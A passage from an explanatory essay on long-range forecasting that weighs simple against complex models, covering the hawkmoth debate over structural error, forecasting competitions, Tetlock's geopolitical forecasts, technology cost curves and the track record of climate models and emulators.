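The pond casino took bets on the state of the pond in a particular week. Nabergall and colleagues point out that climate scientists ask a different kind of question. A weather forecast follows one path from today's conditions, while a climate projection estimates how averages shift when something outside the system, such as greenhouse gases, acts on it. Nobody can forecast London's weather for a given day in July 2050, but we can safely forecast that July will be warmer than January, because the sun will be higher. In *Missing the Forest for the Fish*, Goodwin and Winsberg (2016) call the hawkmoth case an argument by analogy and argue that differences like this weaken it for a great many predictive models.

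The pond example gives this some support. Frigg and colleagues ran their ensemble for longer and found that the model's distribution and the true one looked alike again at weeks 16 and 32. By then neither distribution was useful for forecasting a particular week, but the model could still describe how often the pond reaches a given level. Under the logistic map, for example, the pond is more than 90% full about one week in five.

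Bradley and colleagues reply that this recovery is a feature of their example, and that nearby equations need not have similar long-run statistics. They are right, as the logistic map itself shows. With 3.82 in place of the 4, the population wanders irregularly over most of the range forever, but with 3.83 it settles, from almost any start, into a repeating cycle of about 16%, 50% and 96%, and never comes near 30% again. The two rules differ by at most 0.0025 in a single week, half the error in the original demonstration. Real ponds also suffer random disturbances, and some climate mathematicians expect that adding noise to a model will make its statistics less sensitive to small changes, though Lam treats this as a line of research rather than an established result.

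Bradley and colleagues also object that a changing climate has no fixed long-run distribution for a model to match. That is true, but it doesn't rule out forecasting how an average responds to an external influence. It does mean that matching the past climate cannot by itself show that a model's predicted response is right. Averaging removes most of the dependence on today's weather but not the structural error. Lam cites a 2009 analysis by Hawkins and Sutton, who found that disagreement between models outweighs natural variability in forecasts of decade-average surface temperature at longer horizons.

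The two sides disagree less about actual forecasts than their titles suggest. Frigg and colleagues criticized projects such as the UK Climate Projections of 2009, which gave probabilities for the temperature on the hottest day in central London in 2080. Bradley and colleagues cite another of its forecasts, a 50% chance that precipitation in London would fall by 20–30% by 2080. Neither group used the hawkmoth effect to question human-caused warming, which Frigg and colleagues say basic physics and observations support. The accuracy of past projections of global average temperature has to be judged against measurements.

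### When a small error is fatal

*Climate Models and the Irrelevance of Chaos* (Dethier 2021) argues that philosophers have spent too much effort on whether structural error has its own version of chaos. Chaos-like behaviour is neither necessary nor sufficient for a small error in a model's dynamics to produce wrong results. The rule that adds 0.005 a week produces a large error without any chaos, and the pond's long-run behaviour survives a small error despite the chaos.

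The effect of a small error on a distant forecast depends on how the system responds to it. Suppose that a model's equations add an error of 0.005 at every step, always in the same direction. If the system returns towards a normal level, losing half of any departure at each step, the total error never exceeds 0.01, however distant the forecast. If nothing pulls the system back, the error reaches 0.125 after 25 steps and keeps growing by 0.005 a step. If errors double at each step, the total passes 1 by the eighth step. The trend models of death rates and technology costs behave like the second case, because their shocks are permanent. In these models, a small structural error becomes serious over decades only if it stays in the same direction.

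Frigg and colleagues concede that how much damage structural error does depends on how detailed a prediction the forecaster wants. It is trivial to forecast that the pond will stay between empty and full, but impossible to say which bin it will be in a year from now. When the forecast is of an exact state far beyond the doubling time of errors, simplifying the model for tractability loses almost no accuracy, because a fuller model that is still slightly wrong fails only a few steps later. Simplification can do the most harm to forecasts of averages, where a better model might succeed, especially when the omitted term determines which side of a threshold the system is on, as with 3.82 and 3.83.

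Forecasters rarely know in advance whether they are near such a threshold, but they can change their equations in plausible ways and see which results survive. Lam quotes the mathematicians Guckenheimer and Holmes, who held that only the properties of a system that persist under such changes are physically relevant. This check can work even when nobody has thought of the right equation. If the pond forecaster, unaware of the missing term, had tried 3.99 in place of 4, the eight-week forecasts would have changed drastically from many starting points, which is a good reason to distrust them. The check gives no warning about a cause that has had no effect so far and appears in none of the alternative equations.

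## Have simple methods forecast worse than complex ones?

In theory, either a simple or a complex model can forecast more accurately, depending on how noisy the data are, how strong the omitted causes are and whether the trend breaks. Forecasters have compared the two directly many times, but mostly on forecasts of next month's sales or next year's economy. Only a few of these comparisons cover forecasts ten or more years ahead.

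### Ninety-seven comparisons

Green and Armstrong (2015), in *Simple versus complex forecasting*, make one of the strongest published cases for simple methods. They collected 97 comparisons from 32 papers. In 81 of them, the simple method was more accurate than the complex one or about as accurate. In the 25 papers that gave numbers, the complex methods' errors were 27% larger on average. Green and Armstrong conclude that clients who care about accuracy should accept forecasts only from simple procedures.

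They call a method simple if the people who use its forecasts can understand how it works, what knowledge it contains, how its parts fit together and how the forecast bears on a decision. The definition doesn't depend on the number of variables or the effort of building the model. Simplicity in this sense is very different from simplification for tractability.

In one of the review's examples, Andreas Graefe took all 27 causal variables used in nine established regression models of US presidential elections and gave them equal weights in a single model. Its errors were 48% smaller than the typical regression model's and 29% smaller than the best one's. The review counts this as evidence for simplicity, since anyone can understand adding up 27 scores. But Graefe's model left out fewer causes than the models it beat. It gained accuracy by using equal weights, because estimating 27 separate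 weights from a handful of elections would have added a great deal of variance.

The review's evidence on conflicts is similar. Green asked people to act out the roles of the parties in eight real disputes and took the typical outcome as the forecast. These forecasts had 47% less error than those of game theorists. The review classes game theory as the complex method, and it is harder to follow than role-playing. But a game-theoretic model usually reduces a dispute to a few players with stated payoffs, while role-players keep much more of the situation in view. So we can't tell from the review whether a forecaster should leave out known causes, and some of its evidence suggests keeping them in.

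The way Green and Armstrong gathered papers also matters. They searched by keyword, followed up references and wrote to researchers. They were looking mainly for studies in which complexity helped, and they asked for counterexamples on email lists. They received few usable ones, largely because respondents took a complex model to be one with many variables, which the definition rules out. The reviewers also decided themselves which method in each comparison was simple, grouped ties with wins for simplicity, and drew some evidence from the special journal issue that their article introduces. Two researchers who had tested neural networks disputed the review's reading of their results. Green and Armstrong call their estimate crude and do not claim that their search was comprehensive.

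The studies mostly cover short-range forecasts of tomorrow's share prices, weekly economic indicators, business series up to 18 months ahead and air traffic one to three years ahead. Only a 1997 review by Stanley Smith covers population projections, which often run for decades. Smith found six studies in which complex models were no more accurate than simpler ones and one in which they were more accurate.

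### Later competitions

Some of the evidence for simple methods comes from competitions organised by the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis. Entrants forecast the same set of series, and the organisers score them on later values the entrants have not seen. In the first competition, published in 1982, the average percentage errors of the two simplest suitable methods were 34% lower than those of the more complex methods. The advantage was 27% in the second competition and only about 1% in the third, published in 2000. Green and Armstrong suggest that by then entrants had learned how hard simple methods were to beat, and submitted fewer of the complex methods that had failed badly.

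The results changed in the fourth competition, M4, which used 100,000 time series and ended in 2018. Slawek Smyl won with a hybrid of a neural network and exponential smoothing, a standard method that averages past values, giving the most weight to recent ones. His errors were nearly 10% smaller than those of the organisers' benchmark, an average of three exponential-smoothing forecasts. Most of the other leading entries combined several statistical methods. The six entries that relied on machine learning alone were all less accurate than the benchmark.

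Machine learning did far better in the 2020 M5 competition, where entrants forecast the daily sales of Walmart products for the next 28 days. The winner averaged several models built from decision trees, and its errors were more than 20% smaller than those of the best exponential-smoothing benchmark. However, fewer than one in ten of the 5,507 teams beat that benchmark.

Much of the 2015 review compares simple methods with the average complex one, and the M5 results show a weakness in this approach. The average M5 entrant forecast less accurately than exponential smoothing, which favours simplicity, but a forecaster who could identify a good complex method beforehand would draw the opposite conclusion. Retailers can do this by testing a method on last month's sales and dropping it if it fails. Someone forecasting 2050 can't run such a test, and should perhaps pay more attention to how the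 typical complex method performs.

In the M6 competition, which ran for a year from early 2022, entrants forecast how 100 shares and funds would rank by their returns over the next four weeks. Only about a quarter of the teams beat a benchmark that assigned every asset the same probabilities. Complex methods add little accuracy when the data contain hardly any predictable pattern.

The newest complex methods are large pretrained models. Each is a neural network trained on a huge collection of series, which can then forecast series outside its training data, usually without further fitting. In 2025 Shchur and colleagues published *fev-bench*, a set of 100 forecasting tasks from seven fields. On these tasks, the best pretrained models were more accurate on average than the classical statistical methods, and much more accurate than a forecast that repeats the previous season's values.

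These gains are consistent with the trade-off between bias and variance. A neural network fitted to one short series has too many parameters for the data. In a 2011 competition, the typical neural network was 4% less accurate than a no-change forecast. Smyl's hybrid, the M5 winner and the pretrained models all learned from many series, so they could use many more parameters without excessive estimation variance.

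This is hard to repeat for distant forecasts. Nearly all the tasks in these competitions involve forecasting between a few hours and six years ahead, and a method can learn from thousands of past cases with known outcomes. There are very few past thirty-year periods to learn from, and different countries' records for the same period reflect the same wars, pandemics and oil shocks. The competitions show that complex methods can win when data are plentiful, but they provide little evidence about which methods forecast better when data are scarce and the world may change.

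### Ten years or more ahead

Muehlhauser's 2019 review for Open Philanthropy found little to learn from past long-range forecasts, partly because hardly any exercises had several people or methods answer the same questions. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether a simpler method would have done better. Forecasters also had little incentive to be accurate, because most exercises had no plan for checking the answers.

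The forecasts in the review vary widely in quality. A 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. Nobody can score a 1964 forecast that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser commissioned a new study of old forecasts from researchers who had done similar work, but they interpreted every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. This led to some odd verdicts, and the review advises against drawing major conclusions from the study.

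Muehlhauser also encouraged the psychologist Philip Tetlock to score old forecasts that were nearly due. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, report on forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. Both groups estimated the chances that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast whether particular borders would change.

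Each forecast's Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. A score of zero is perfect, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The researchers compared the forecasters with two very crude models. The no-change forecast gave every event a probability of zero. The base-rate forecast gave every country on the list the same probability, equal to the share of events that occurred, which no forecaster could have known at the time.

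| Average Brier score (lower is better) | Nuclear, 10 years | Nuclear, 25 years | Borders, 10 years | Borders, 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-change forecast | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Base-rate forecast | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Non-specialists | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Specialists | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

Both groups beat both models at these horizons. Specialists in nuclear proliferation clearly outperformed other educated forecasters, but specialists in border disputes had no advantage. Errors grew with the horizon about two and a half times as fast for borders as for proliferation.

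This comparison is between unaided judgement and models too simple to distinguish Pakistan from Brazil. A slightly richer model might have closed the gap. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that four questions might be enough to reproduce the specialists' forecasts: whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it feels its existence is threatened, whether alliances or treaties could reassure it, and whether outside pressure or help could make it abandon the programme. This is a conjecture, but it fits older research in which simple formulas reproduced expert judgements in many fields.

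Tetlock's team also checked the forecasters against a simple formula. If an event has probability f in each period and the periods are independent, its probability over T periods is

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

If the risk is constant, someone who gives an event a 20% chance in five years should give it 36% over ten years and 67% over twenty-five. Most forecasters gave long-range probabilities lower than their own five-year numbers implied. The proliferation specialists came closest to the constant-risk formula. Constant risk is itself a simplification, but the formula still seems a useful check on judgement.

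The evidence is weaker than the scores make it look. The nuclear results depend on status changes in only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea. The researchers chose subjects that change slowly to give forecasters a fair chance. Participants spent about a minute on each country, and 65% of their answers were zero, partly because the scale had no option between 0 and 10%.

A single event, a nuclear war in the ten years after 1997, could also have reversed the ranking. Proliferation specialists gave it a 5% chance and the others gave it 13%, so if it had happened, the specialists would have had the worse average Brier score on that question, 0.85 against 0.73.

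Economists have tested long-range models on far more data. Granger and Jeon (*Long-term forecasting and evaluation*, 2007) expect straight lines and constant growth rates to dominate forecasts thirty years ahead, but they also expect these trends to break at unknown points, eventually making the forecasts unsatisfactory. When they used simple models to forecast national output ten and fifteen years ahead, the outcome almost always fell within the 90% range. This test compared the models only with actual outcomes, not with more complex models.

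*An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Lunsford and West, 2024) compares six models by backtesting them on 136 annual series, such as economic growth, inflation and interest rates. Most of the series cover about 150 years. Each model forecast a series' average over the next 10, 25 or 50 years using only that series' past values, and gave a range that should have contained the outcome 68% of the time.

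Some of these series, including growth and inflation, tend to return to a normal level. For them, the simplest model assumes that every year is an independent draw around the past average. Its ranges were too narrow and typically contained only 42% of outcomes at 25 years. Adding one parameter, for how strongly each year depends on the last, corrected most of this overconfidence and raised the figure to 66%. The most elaborate model, which draws on slow cycles in the data and lets the series' persistence vary, reached 67%. On a score that penalises both wide ranges and missed outcomes, the three models were within about 3% of each other.

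The choice between simple models mattered far more. For the same series, a random walk, which treats every shock as permanent, gave ranges that typically contained 98% of outcomes at 25 years. Its score was about five times as bad as the simplest model's. For interest rates and other series that wander, the ranking reversed. The random walk's ranges typically contained 72% of outcomes, compared with 9% for the model based on the past average. At fifty years, none of the six models was well calibrated for either kind of series.

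A very small model can therefore forecast reasonably well over 25 years, provided it correctly represents whether shocks fade. But Lunsford and West left models that include other causes, or breaks, to future research. Also, 150 years of data contain at most four separate 25-year test periods for each series, after setting aside the early years needed to start the model.

### Technology costs

Technology costs allow the cleanest long-range comparison of simple and complex methods, because records exist for dozens of technologies and forecasters have used both simple trends and large energy models to predict the same quantities.

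The simplest rule is a generalised form of Moore's law, in which a technology's cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. Farmer and Lafond used this rule in their backtests of 53 technologies. Wright's law, which dates from 1936, relates cost to production instead:

cost = A · Q^(−b)

Q is the total number of units ever made, A is a constant and b measures how fast costs fall with experience. Each doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so if b is 0.32, every doubling makes the technology about 20% cheaper.

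Wright's law and a yearly cost trend give the same forecast as long as production keeps growing at the same rate. The energy supplied by solar panels grew by an average of 44% a year for thirty years. At that rate, total production doubles about every two years, and a technology that gets 20% cheaper with each doubling falls in cost by about 11% a year. If growth slowed to 10% a year, the cost would fall by only 3% a year under Wright's law. After 25 years it would be about 46% of its starting level, compared with 5% if the old yearly trend had continued.

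Wright's law therefore includes a cause, cumulative production, that the yearly trend leaves out. Including it has barely improved forecasts in backtests. Nagy and colleagues (2013), whose work the earlier backtests built on, found the two rules roughly tied for first place among several alternatives. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found Wright's law only slightly more accurate. When one rule's forecast was too high, the other's usually was too, and by a similar amount. Most technologies in the records were still in their growth phase, when cumulative production rises almost in step with time and a trend line captures its effect. The test therefore can't show how accurate the yearly trend will be when a market fills up.

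Some researchers have suggested adding patents and research spending to technology forecasting models. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) leaves them out because the data are scarce, the extra parameters can lead to poor forecasts, and nobody had tested such models properly.

Way and colleagues chose Wright's law because they wanted costs to respond to investment. The version they used also produces a range for each forecast, and the errors in earlier backtests, which looked up to twenty years ahead, closely matched those ranges.

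They then compared this record with that of integrated assessment models, which represent the world's energy system and economy together and inform IPCC reports. Nine modelling teams had produced 2,905 projections of how fast the investment cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was a fall of 2.6% a year and none was as high as 6%, but the cost actually fell by 15% a year. At these rates, a solar installation that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost about $77 in 2020 under the average projection and no less than $54 under the most optimistic one, compared with an actual cost of about $20.

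In 2010, researchers used a basic form of Wright's law to predict solar costs in 2020. According to Way and colleagues, this forecast was far more accurate than any projection from the integrated assessment models or the International Energy Agency.

The large models' errors are not clear evidence that simpler methods forecast better, because they came from restrictions the modellers added. Most of the large models contain Wright's law too. They let costs determine how much solar power the world builds, and building more lowers the cost. Many assume that decision-makers foresee all this, and without some restraint the models would have the world building solar plants faster than anyone could. In reality, factories, power grids, permits and politics limit the speed, and these are hard to model. So the modellers limited how fast a technology can spread and set "floor costs" below which its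 price can never fall.

Those limits are simplifications for tractability, even though they appear in some of the most detailed models in the field. Way and colleagues know of no evidence for floor costs, and solar costs have repeatedly fallen below the floors that modellers set. The limits always make renewable energy more expensive and scarcer in the models, so averaging across nine teams could not cancel the errors.

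The comparison is not entirely fair to the large models. Their projections depend on assumed policies, and their builders did not intend them as forecasts. Way and colleagues did, however, use the scenarios with the strongest climate policies when they plotted past projections of solar electricity costs. The large models also had to work out how much solar power the world would build. In their backtests for solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers (machines that make hydrogen from water), Way and colleagues applied Wright's law to the true production figures for the later years, which a forecaster would have had to guess.

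Solar modules cost 82 cents per watt of capacity in 2013, after falling by about 10% a year since 1980. Extending that trend to 2024 gives about 26 cents, but by then Chinese manufacturers were selling modules for roughly 10 cents a watt. The trend forecast was therefore too high by a factor of two or more, and a no-change forecast was too high by a factor of about eight. The simple trend was more accurate than assuming no change, but like the large models, it overestimated the price.

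Solar power is also a favourable case for simple methods, and it is now well known because its cost fell so far. Way and colleagues note that the inflation-adjusted costs of most technologies have stayed roughly constant, and that the large models do better on mature fuels such as coal and gas. Coal's price has shown no long-run trend for about 150 years.

Nuclear power is a more awkward comparison because it reached the market at about the same time as solar. The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, and solar cells powered a satellite two years later. Since then, solar modules have become thousands of times cheaper, while electricity from US nuclear plants has become two or three times more expensive. Farmer and Lafond point out that expert forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. A trend fitted to the first few plants might have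 revealed the problem sooner, but in the late 1950s neither technology had a trend to fit.

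## Did simple climate models predict warming as well as complex ones?

Simple climate models have predicted the rise in average global temperature about as well as complex ones. Climate scientists have published warming projections since 1970, some from models with a single main equation and others from simulations that needed the largest computers of their day, and enough time has passed to compare both kinds with measured temperatures. The result is some of the best evidence that a heavily simplified model can forecast well decades ahead, but it depends a lot on the nature of global temperature and does not hold for rainfall or ice.

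### From one equation to a simulated planet

An energy balance model treats the whole planet as one object that gains and loses heat. Greenhouse gases reduce the heat that escapes to space, and climate scientists call the resulting imbalance the forcing, in watts per square metre. A warmer planet radiates more heat, and the ocean soaks some up too. While the forcing rises slowly and steadily, warming stays close to

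T = F / (λ + κ)

T is the warming in degrees Celsius and F is the forcing. For each degree of warming, λ is the extra heat that escapes to space and κ is the heat that the ocean takes up. Every doubling of the carbon dioxide concentration adds about 3.7 to F. The concentration has risen from about 284 parts per million before industrialisation to about 420, which makes F about 2.1. If λ is 1.2 and κ is 0.7, carbon dioxide alone has warmed the world by 1.1 degrees.

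An energy balance model cannot calculate λ, which depends on how clouds, water vapour and snow respond to warming. Larger models are designed to calculate it. A single-column model represents the atmosphere as one vertical column of air and calculates the temperature at each height. Models of intermediate complexity add some geography, for example by averaging conditions around each band of latitude. General circulation models divide the atmosphere and ocean into a three-dimensional grid and calculate the winds, currents, heat and moisture in every cell. Earth system models add processes such as the uptake of carbon by forests and oceans.

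Lütjens, Ferrari and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The Impact of Internal Variability on Benchmarking Deep Learning Climate Emulators* that simulating one 250-year emissions pathway five times in this detail would cost about $325,000 in rented computing.

Even the largest models contain many simplifications that make them tractable. Most clouds are smaller than a grid cell, so modellers represent them with approximate formulas. Fildes and Kourentzes (2011), in *Validation and forecasting accuracy in models of climate change*, point out that modellers must rely on judgement for much of this work because they have too few observations to settle all the adjustable numbers.

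### Seventeen old projections

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, searched for papers that projected both future warming and the greenhouse gas levels behind it. They found 14 projections in 11 papers published between 1970 and 1993, and added the main projections from the IPCC's reports of 1990, 1995 and 2001. They compared each projection with the temperatures measured from its publication until 2017, or until the projection ended. They counted a projection as consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero.

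Ten of the 17 projections were consistent as issued. Four of the others had too much warming and three had too little. Some of these errors came from the inputs, since modellers had to guess future emissions and most of them overestimated carbon dioxide. To test the equations separately, Hausfather and colleagues calculated how much each model warmed for a given forcing:

implied response = 3.7 × warming / forcing

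This ratio gives the warming that would accompany a doubling of carbon dioxide. It was consistent with the real-world ratio in 14 of the 17 projections.

The best-known projection in the set, which James Hansen and colleagues published in 1988, featured in testimony to the US Congress. Its middle scenario, which they considered the most plausible, overestimated the subsequent warming by about 54%. But forcing in that scenario also grew 27% faster than it did in reality, mainly because the scenario assumed too much methane and too many halocarbons (a group of industrial gases). Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so the model warmed about a fifth too much per unit of forcing, which is within the uncertainty of the measurements.

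Gavin Schmidt, one of Hausfather's co-authors, concluded in his 2019 blog post *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* that the models had done remarkably well. Roger Pielke Jr., a long-standing critic of how climate scientists check their forecasts, commented below the post that their study confirmed the 1988 forecasts "ran hot". Both are right, because the forecast was too warm but most of the excess came from the emissions fed into the model.

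The study also gives each projection a skill score, which is 1 for a perfect projection and 0 for one no better than a no-change forecast. A score of 0.7 means roughly that the projected trend missed by 30% of the actual warming. Grouped by type of model, the results are:

| Type of model | Projections | Consistent as issued | Consistent given the forcing | Average skill as issued | Average skill given the forcing |
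|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy balance, 1970–1981 | 10 | 6 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Energy balance fitted to general circulation models (IPCC, 1990–2001) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| General circulation, 1988 and 1993 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.56 | 0.69 |

The table shows no clear advantage for the complex models, but it isn't enough evidence to conclude that the simple ones were better. Three of the four general circulation projections come from Hansen's 1988 model, run with different emissions. The groups also cover different years, and the individual scores are very uncertain. One of Hansen's scenarios held greenhouse gases roughly constant after 2000, which makes the ratio of warming to forcing misleading. Excluding that scenario raises the complex models' average skill given the forcing from 0.69 to 0.82.

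The simple models also depended on the complex ones. Most early energy balance models used a single-column or general circulation model's estimate of the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The IPCC fitted its simple models directly to the results of general circulation models. Simple models could therefore produce good projections partly because complex models already existed.

### Good projections from offsetting errors

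Several models from the 1970s made accurate projections because the errors from two simplifications offset each other. The models left out the ocean's slow uptake of heat, so the atmosphere adjusted to new forcing immediately. This is equivalent to setting κ to zero in the energy balance equation, which, with the values above, raises the warming from today's carbon dioxide from 1.1 degrees to 1.7. But the models also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too small.

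J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection is the clearest example of a simple model whose errors offset each other. Its skill score was 0.91 for temperature but only 0.41 once Hausfather and colleagues took its forcing into account. The model left out methane and other gases, but it also overestimated the warming that a given forcing would cause. If the omitted gases had grown more slowly, it would have projected too much warming. Nobody could have known in 1970 that the two errors would stay about the same size for thirty years.

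Leaving something out did hurt the least accurate early projection. In 1971, Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider projected far too little warming, with a skill score of 0.19. According to Gavin Schmidt, this was mainly because their calculation left out the sunlight that water vapour absorbs and the way the upper atmosphere adjusts to extra carbon dioxide. Schneider identified the problem in 1975, and his new calculation with Starley Thompson, published in 1981, scored 0.76. It was still an energy balance model, so the improvement came from including the right physics and did not require simulating the whole atmosphere.

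### Why global temperature is forgiving

Conservation of energy rules out most of the ways a global temperature projection could go wrong. Winds and ocean currents move heat around but cannot create it. They can change the global average only by altering how much heat the planet absorbs or radiates, or how much the deep ocean takes up. A model can therefore project the global average well if its forcing, climate feedback (λ) and ocean heat uptake efficiency (κ) are about right.

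The response is also close to linear. Hausfather and colleagues explain that warming stays roughly proportional to forcing if the forcing changes slowly enough and the deep ocean's temperature barely changes. Earlier research suggests that this was true of human-caused warming in the twentieth century. As a result, errors in the parameters do not compound. If λ is really 1.2 but a modeller uses 0.9, with κ at 0.7, the model will predict 19% too much warming after ten years and 19% too much after fifty. In the chaotic fish pond at the centre of the hawkmoth debate, an error of that size would have ruined the forecast within weeks.

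Averaging over the globe also helps, because regional errors and natural fluctuations in different places partly cancel out. The fluctuations that remain have been small compared with the effect of greenhouse gases. George Tselioudis, another commenter on Schmidt's post, argues that this is why energy balance models with no real ocean circulation could capture the trend, even though the period included several record-breaking El Niños (the warm phase of a natural cycle in the Pacific).

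These features make global temperature easy to project only if the modeller includes the main cause of warming. Global temperature changed little between 1940 and 1970, and many people thought the world was cooling. A forecaster who extended that trend would have predicted little or no warming. The early energy balance models left out almost everything about the climate except the effect of carbon dioxide, which was enough to anticipate warming that was barely visible in the temperature record.

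### Climate models against statistical forecasts

By the 1990s the warming trend was well established, and a forecaster could extend it without any physics. To test how well this worked, Fildes and Kourentzes compared forecasts from several statistical methods with those from a version of the UK Hadley Centre's general circulation model that starts from the observed state of the atmosphere and ocean. The statistical methods included Holt's method, which extends a trend that it updates as new data arrive. They also fitted two small neural networks, one using only past temperatures and the other adding carbon dioxide emissions.

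The Hadley model was the most accurate for forecasts one to four years ahead, with an average error of 0.067 degrees, compared with 0.084 for Holt's method.

| Average error in degrees | 10 years ahead, 1992–2007 | 10 years ahead, 1948–2007 | 20 years ahead, 1978–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-change forecast | 0.202 | 0.152 | 0.273 |
| Holt's trend | 0.088 | 0.184 | 0.306 |
| Network, temperatures only | 0.098 | 0.136 | 0.175 |
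| Network with emissions | 0.088 | 0.154 | 0.131 |
| Hadley Centre model | 0.127 | – | – |

Ten years ahead, the Hadley model easily beat the no-change forecast but lost to the trend and to both networks. This is weak evidence against complex climate models, because it covers one model and 16 overlapping forecasts from a period containing only two separate decades. Fildes and Kourentzes acknowledge that testing many statistical methods against a single climate model favours those methods. The test years also begin just after the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, which temporarily cooled the world. That probably worsened the results of the Hadley model, which tended to forecast too much warming, and improved those of the trend method, which tended to forecast too little.

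The accuracy of Holt's trend method depended on the period, as the other columns show. Over the longer run of ten-year forecasts, which includes the flat decades after 1940, it was less accurate than assuming no change. For forecasts twenty years ahead, it was less accurate than assuming no change even over the last thirty years, and the network with emissions was clearly the most accurate. Fildes and Kourentzes have no Hadley forecasts for twenty years ahead, so the comparison with a large climate model goes only to ten years.

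Starting from 2007, the network that used only past temperatures forecast that the world would be 0.35 degrees cooler by 2027, while the one that included emissions forecast that it would be 0.35 degrees warmer. Their errors in the ten-year test had been almost identical, at 0.098 and 0.088 degrees. The years since 2015 have included some of the warmest on record, so the temperature-only network's good score on 16 past forecasts did not make up for leaving out emissions, the main cause of warming.

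Fildes and Kourentzes also found that combining the trend with the Hadley forecasts reduced the error by about 18%, although they measured this on the same data they used to choose the weights. They took this as a sign that the model was missing part of the recent trend. They also argued that it was misguided to rely on such models for policy and to focus mainly on controlling carbon dioxide. That doesn't follow from their evidence, because their most accurate method at twenty years was the one that included emissions, and they accept that a model must link greenhouse gases to temperature to be convincing outside the conditions it was built on.

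### Fitting a simple model to a complex one

Planners often want to know the local effects of an emissions pathway that nobody has simulated. Emulators can estimate these effects with little computation, but researchers usually test them against the large model they imitate, which does not reveal errors that the two share. The IPCC's early energy balance models are a rare case of emulators that researchers have also tested against the real climate, and they predicted global temperature well.

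The most common emulator for local climate is linear pattern scaling. It estimates global temperature as a straight-line function of all the carbon dioxide emitted so far, and then estimates the climate of each place as a straight-line function of global temperature:

local change = w × global warming + b

Each grid cell has its own w and b. If w is 1.5 for temperature in an inland region, that region warms by 1.5 degrees for every degree of global warming. A grid of 96 by 144 cells needs 27,648 values of w and b in total.

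Lütjens and colleagues compared pattern scaling with neural networks on a standard benchmark. The largest network, ClimaX, has 108 million parameters. Each method was trained on one parent model's simulations of the past and of several emissions pathways, then tested on how well it reproduced that model's climate for 2080–2100 under an intermediate pathway left out of the training data. Pattern scaling's errors were lower than ClimaX's by about 8% for local temperature, 15% for rainfall and 16% for heavy rainfall. ClimaX was more accurate on the fourth variable, the difference between daytime and night-time temperatures, and on some global averages. Across all 12 of the benchmark's measures, each of the two methods was more accurate on six.

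Pattern scaling's success with temperature was unsurprising, because local temperature follows global temperature closely. Local rainfall often does not, so a flexible network should have had the advantage there. Lütjens and colleagues suspected that the networks had learned noise. The benchmark averages only three simulations for each pathway, too few to cancel out the random wet and dry decades in each one. A flexible network can fit these as if they were effects of the emissions.

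To test this, they trained pattern scaling and a smaller network, with 485,000 parameters, on another parent model, which its developers had run 50 times for each pathway. Each method was trained on averages of between one and 50 simulations and scored against the average of all 50. With three simulations, pattern scaling predicted local rainfall more accurately. With about six, the two methods were equally accurate, and with all 50, the network's error was about 5% lower. Pattern scaling predicted local temperature more accurately however many simulations the network had, and with all 50 its error was 27% lower.

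Lütjens and colleagues used an invented climate, whose true response they knew, to confirm that the better method can depend on the number of simulations because of the trade-off between bias and variance. Forecasters have only one run of the real climate, so the case for simple methods is even stronger when the data are observations.

### Unfamiliar climates

The benchmark's test pathway lay between the pathways the emulators were trained on. Several papers from 2026 examine the harder case, in which the climate moves outside the training data. Like the benchmark, the first two measure errors against a parent model.

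Agana Navarro, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts*, trained three networks only on simulations of 1850–2014 and tested them on emissions pathways up to 2100. Under very high emissions, rainfall errors rose by 3.5–8.4%. Temperature errors fell slightly for the two simpler networks and rose by 6–8% for ClimaX, which still had the lowest errors overall.

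These small increases are not very reassuring, because all three networks had learned the original climate badly and had little skill to lose. Even for the historical period, their errors were between 0.8 and 1.1, on a scale where the best emulators reach 0.2 to 0.3. The test also did not include a linear method for comparison.

In *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response*, Subel and Zanna (2026) compared a complex ocean model with a simple one. They trained the complex one, an emulator with about 85 million parameters, on a simulated pre-industrial climate, then gave it the winds, heat and sunlight of 6,000 years ago, when the Earth's orbit was slightly different. In the upper Pacific, the emulator reproduced the pattern of the change in the seasons well, with a correlation of 0.87, but the change was only about two-thirds as large as it should have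 been. The simple model, a linear rule that estimated the ocean's state directly from surface conditions, had a correlation of just 0.13.

The large network's advantage was smaller for the long-term change in temperature. In the Southern Ocean, its correlation with the parent model was 0.59, against 0.61 for the linear rule, although it captured more of the size of the change. Between 200 and 1,000 metres down, the global correlation was 0.01, and the emulator did not reproduce the parent model's slow cooling. This was an easy test, because temperatures and salt levels 6,000 years ago were almost entirely within the range the emulator had already seen. Subel and Zanna also found that a lower error on the training climate did not reliably mean a more accurate response to the new one.

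Before trusting an emulator in a warmer world, users could run a less demanding check by training it on a cool season and testing it on a warm one. *No Epoch Like the Present* (2026) compares this check with training on 1979–1988 and testing on 2019–2025. Where the warming signal is strong enough, performance across seasons is a useful guide to performance across decades. The check can't reveal problems that appear only at temperatures above those of any past summer.

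### Rainfall, ice and thresholds

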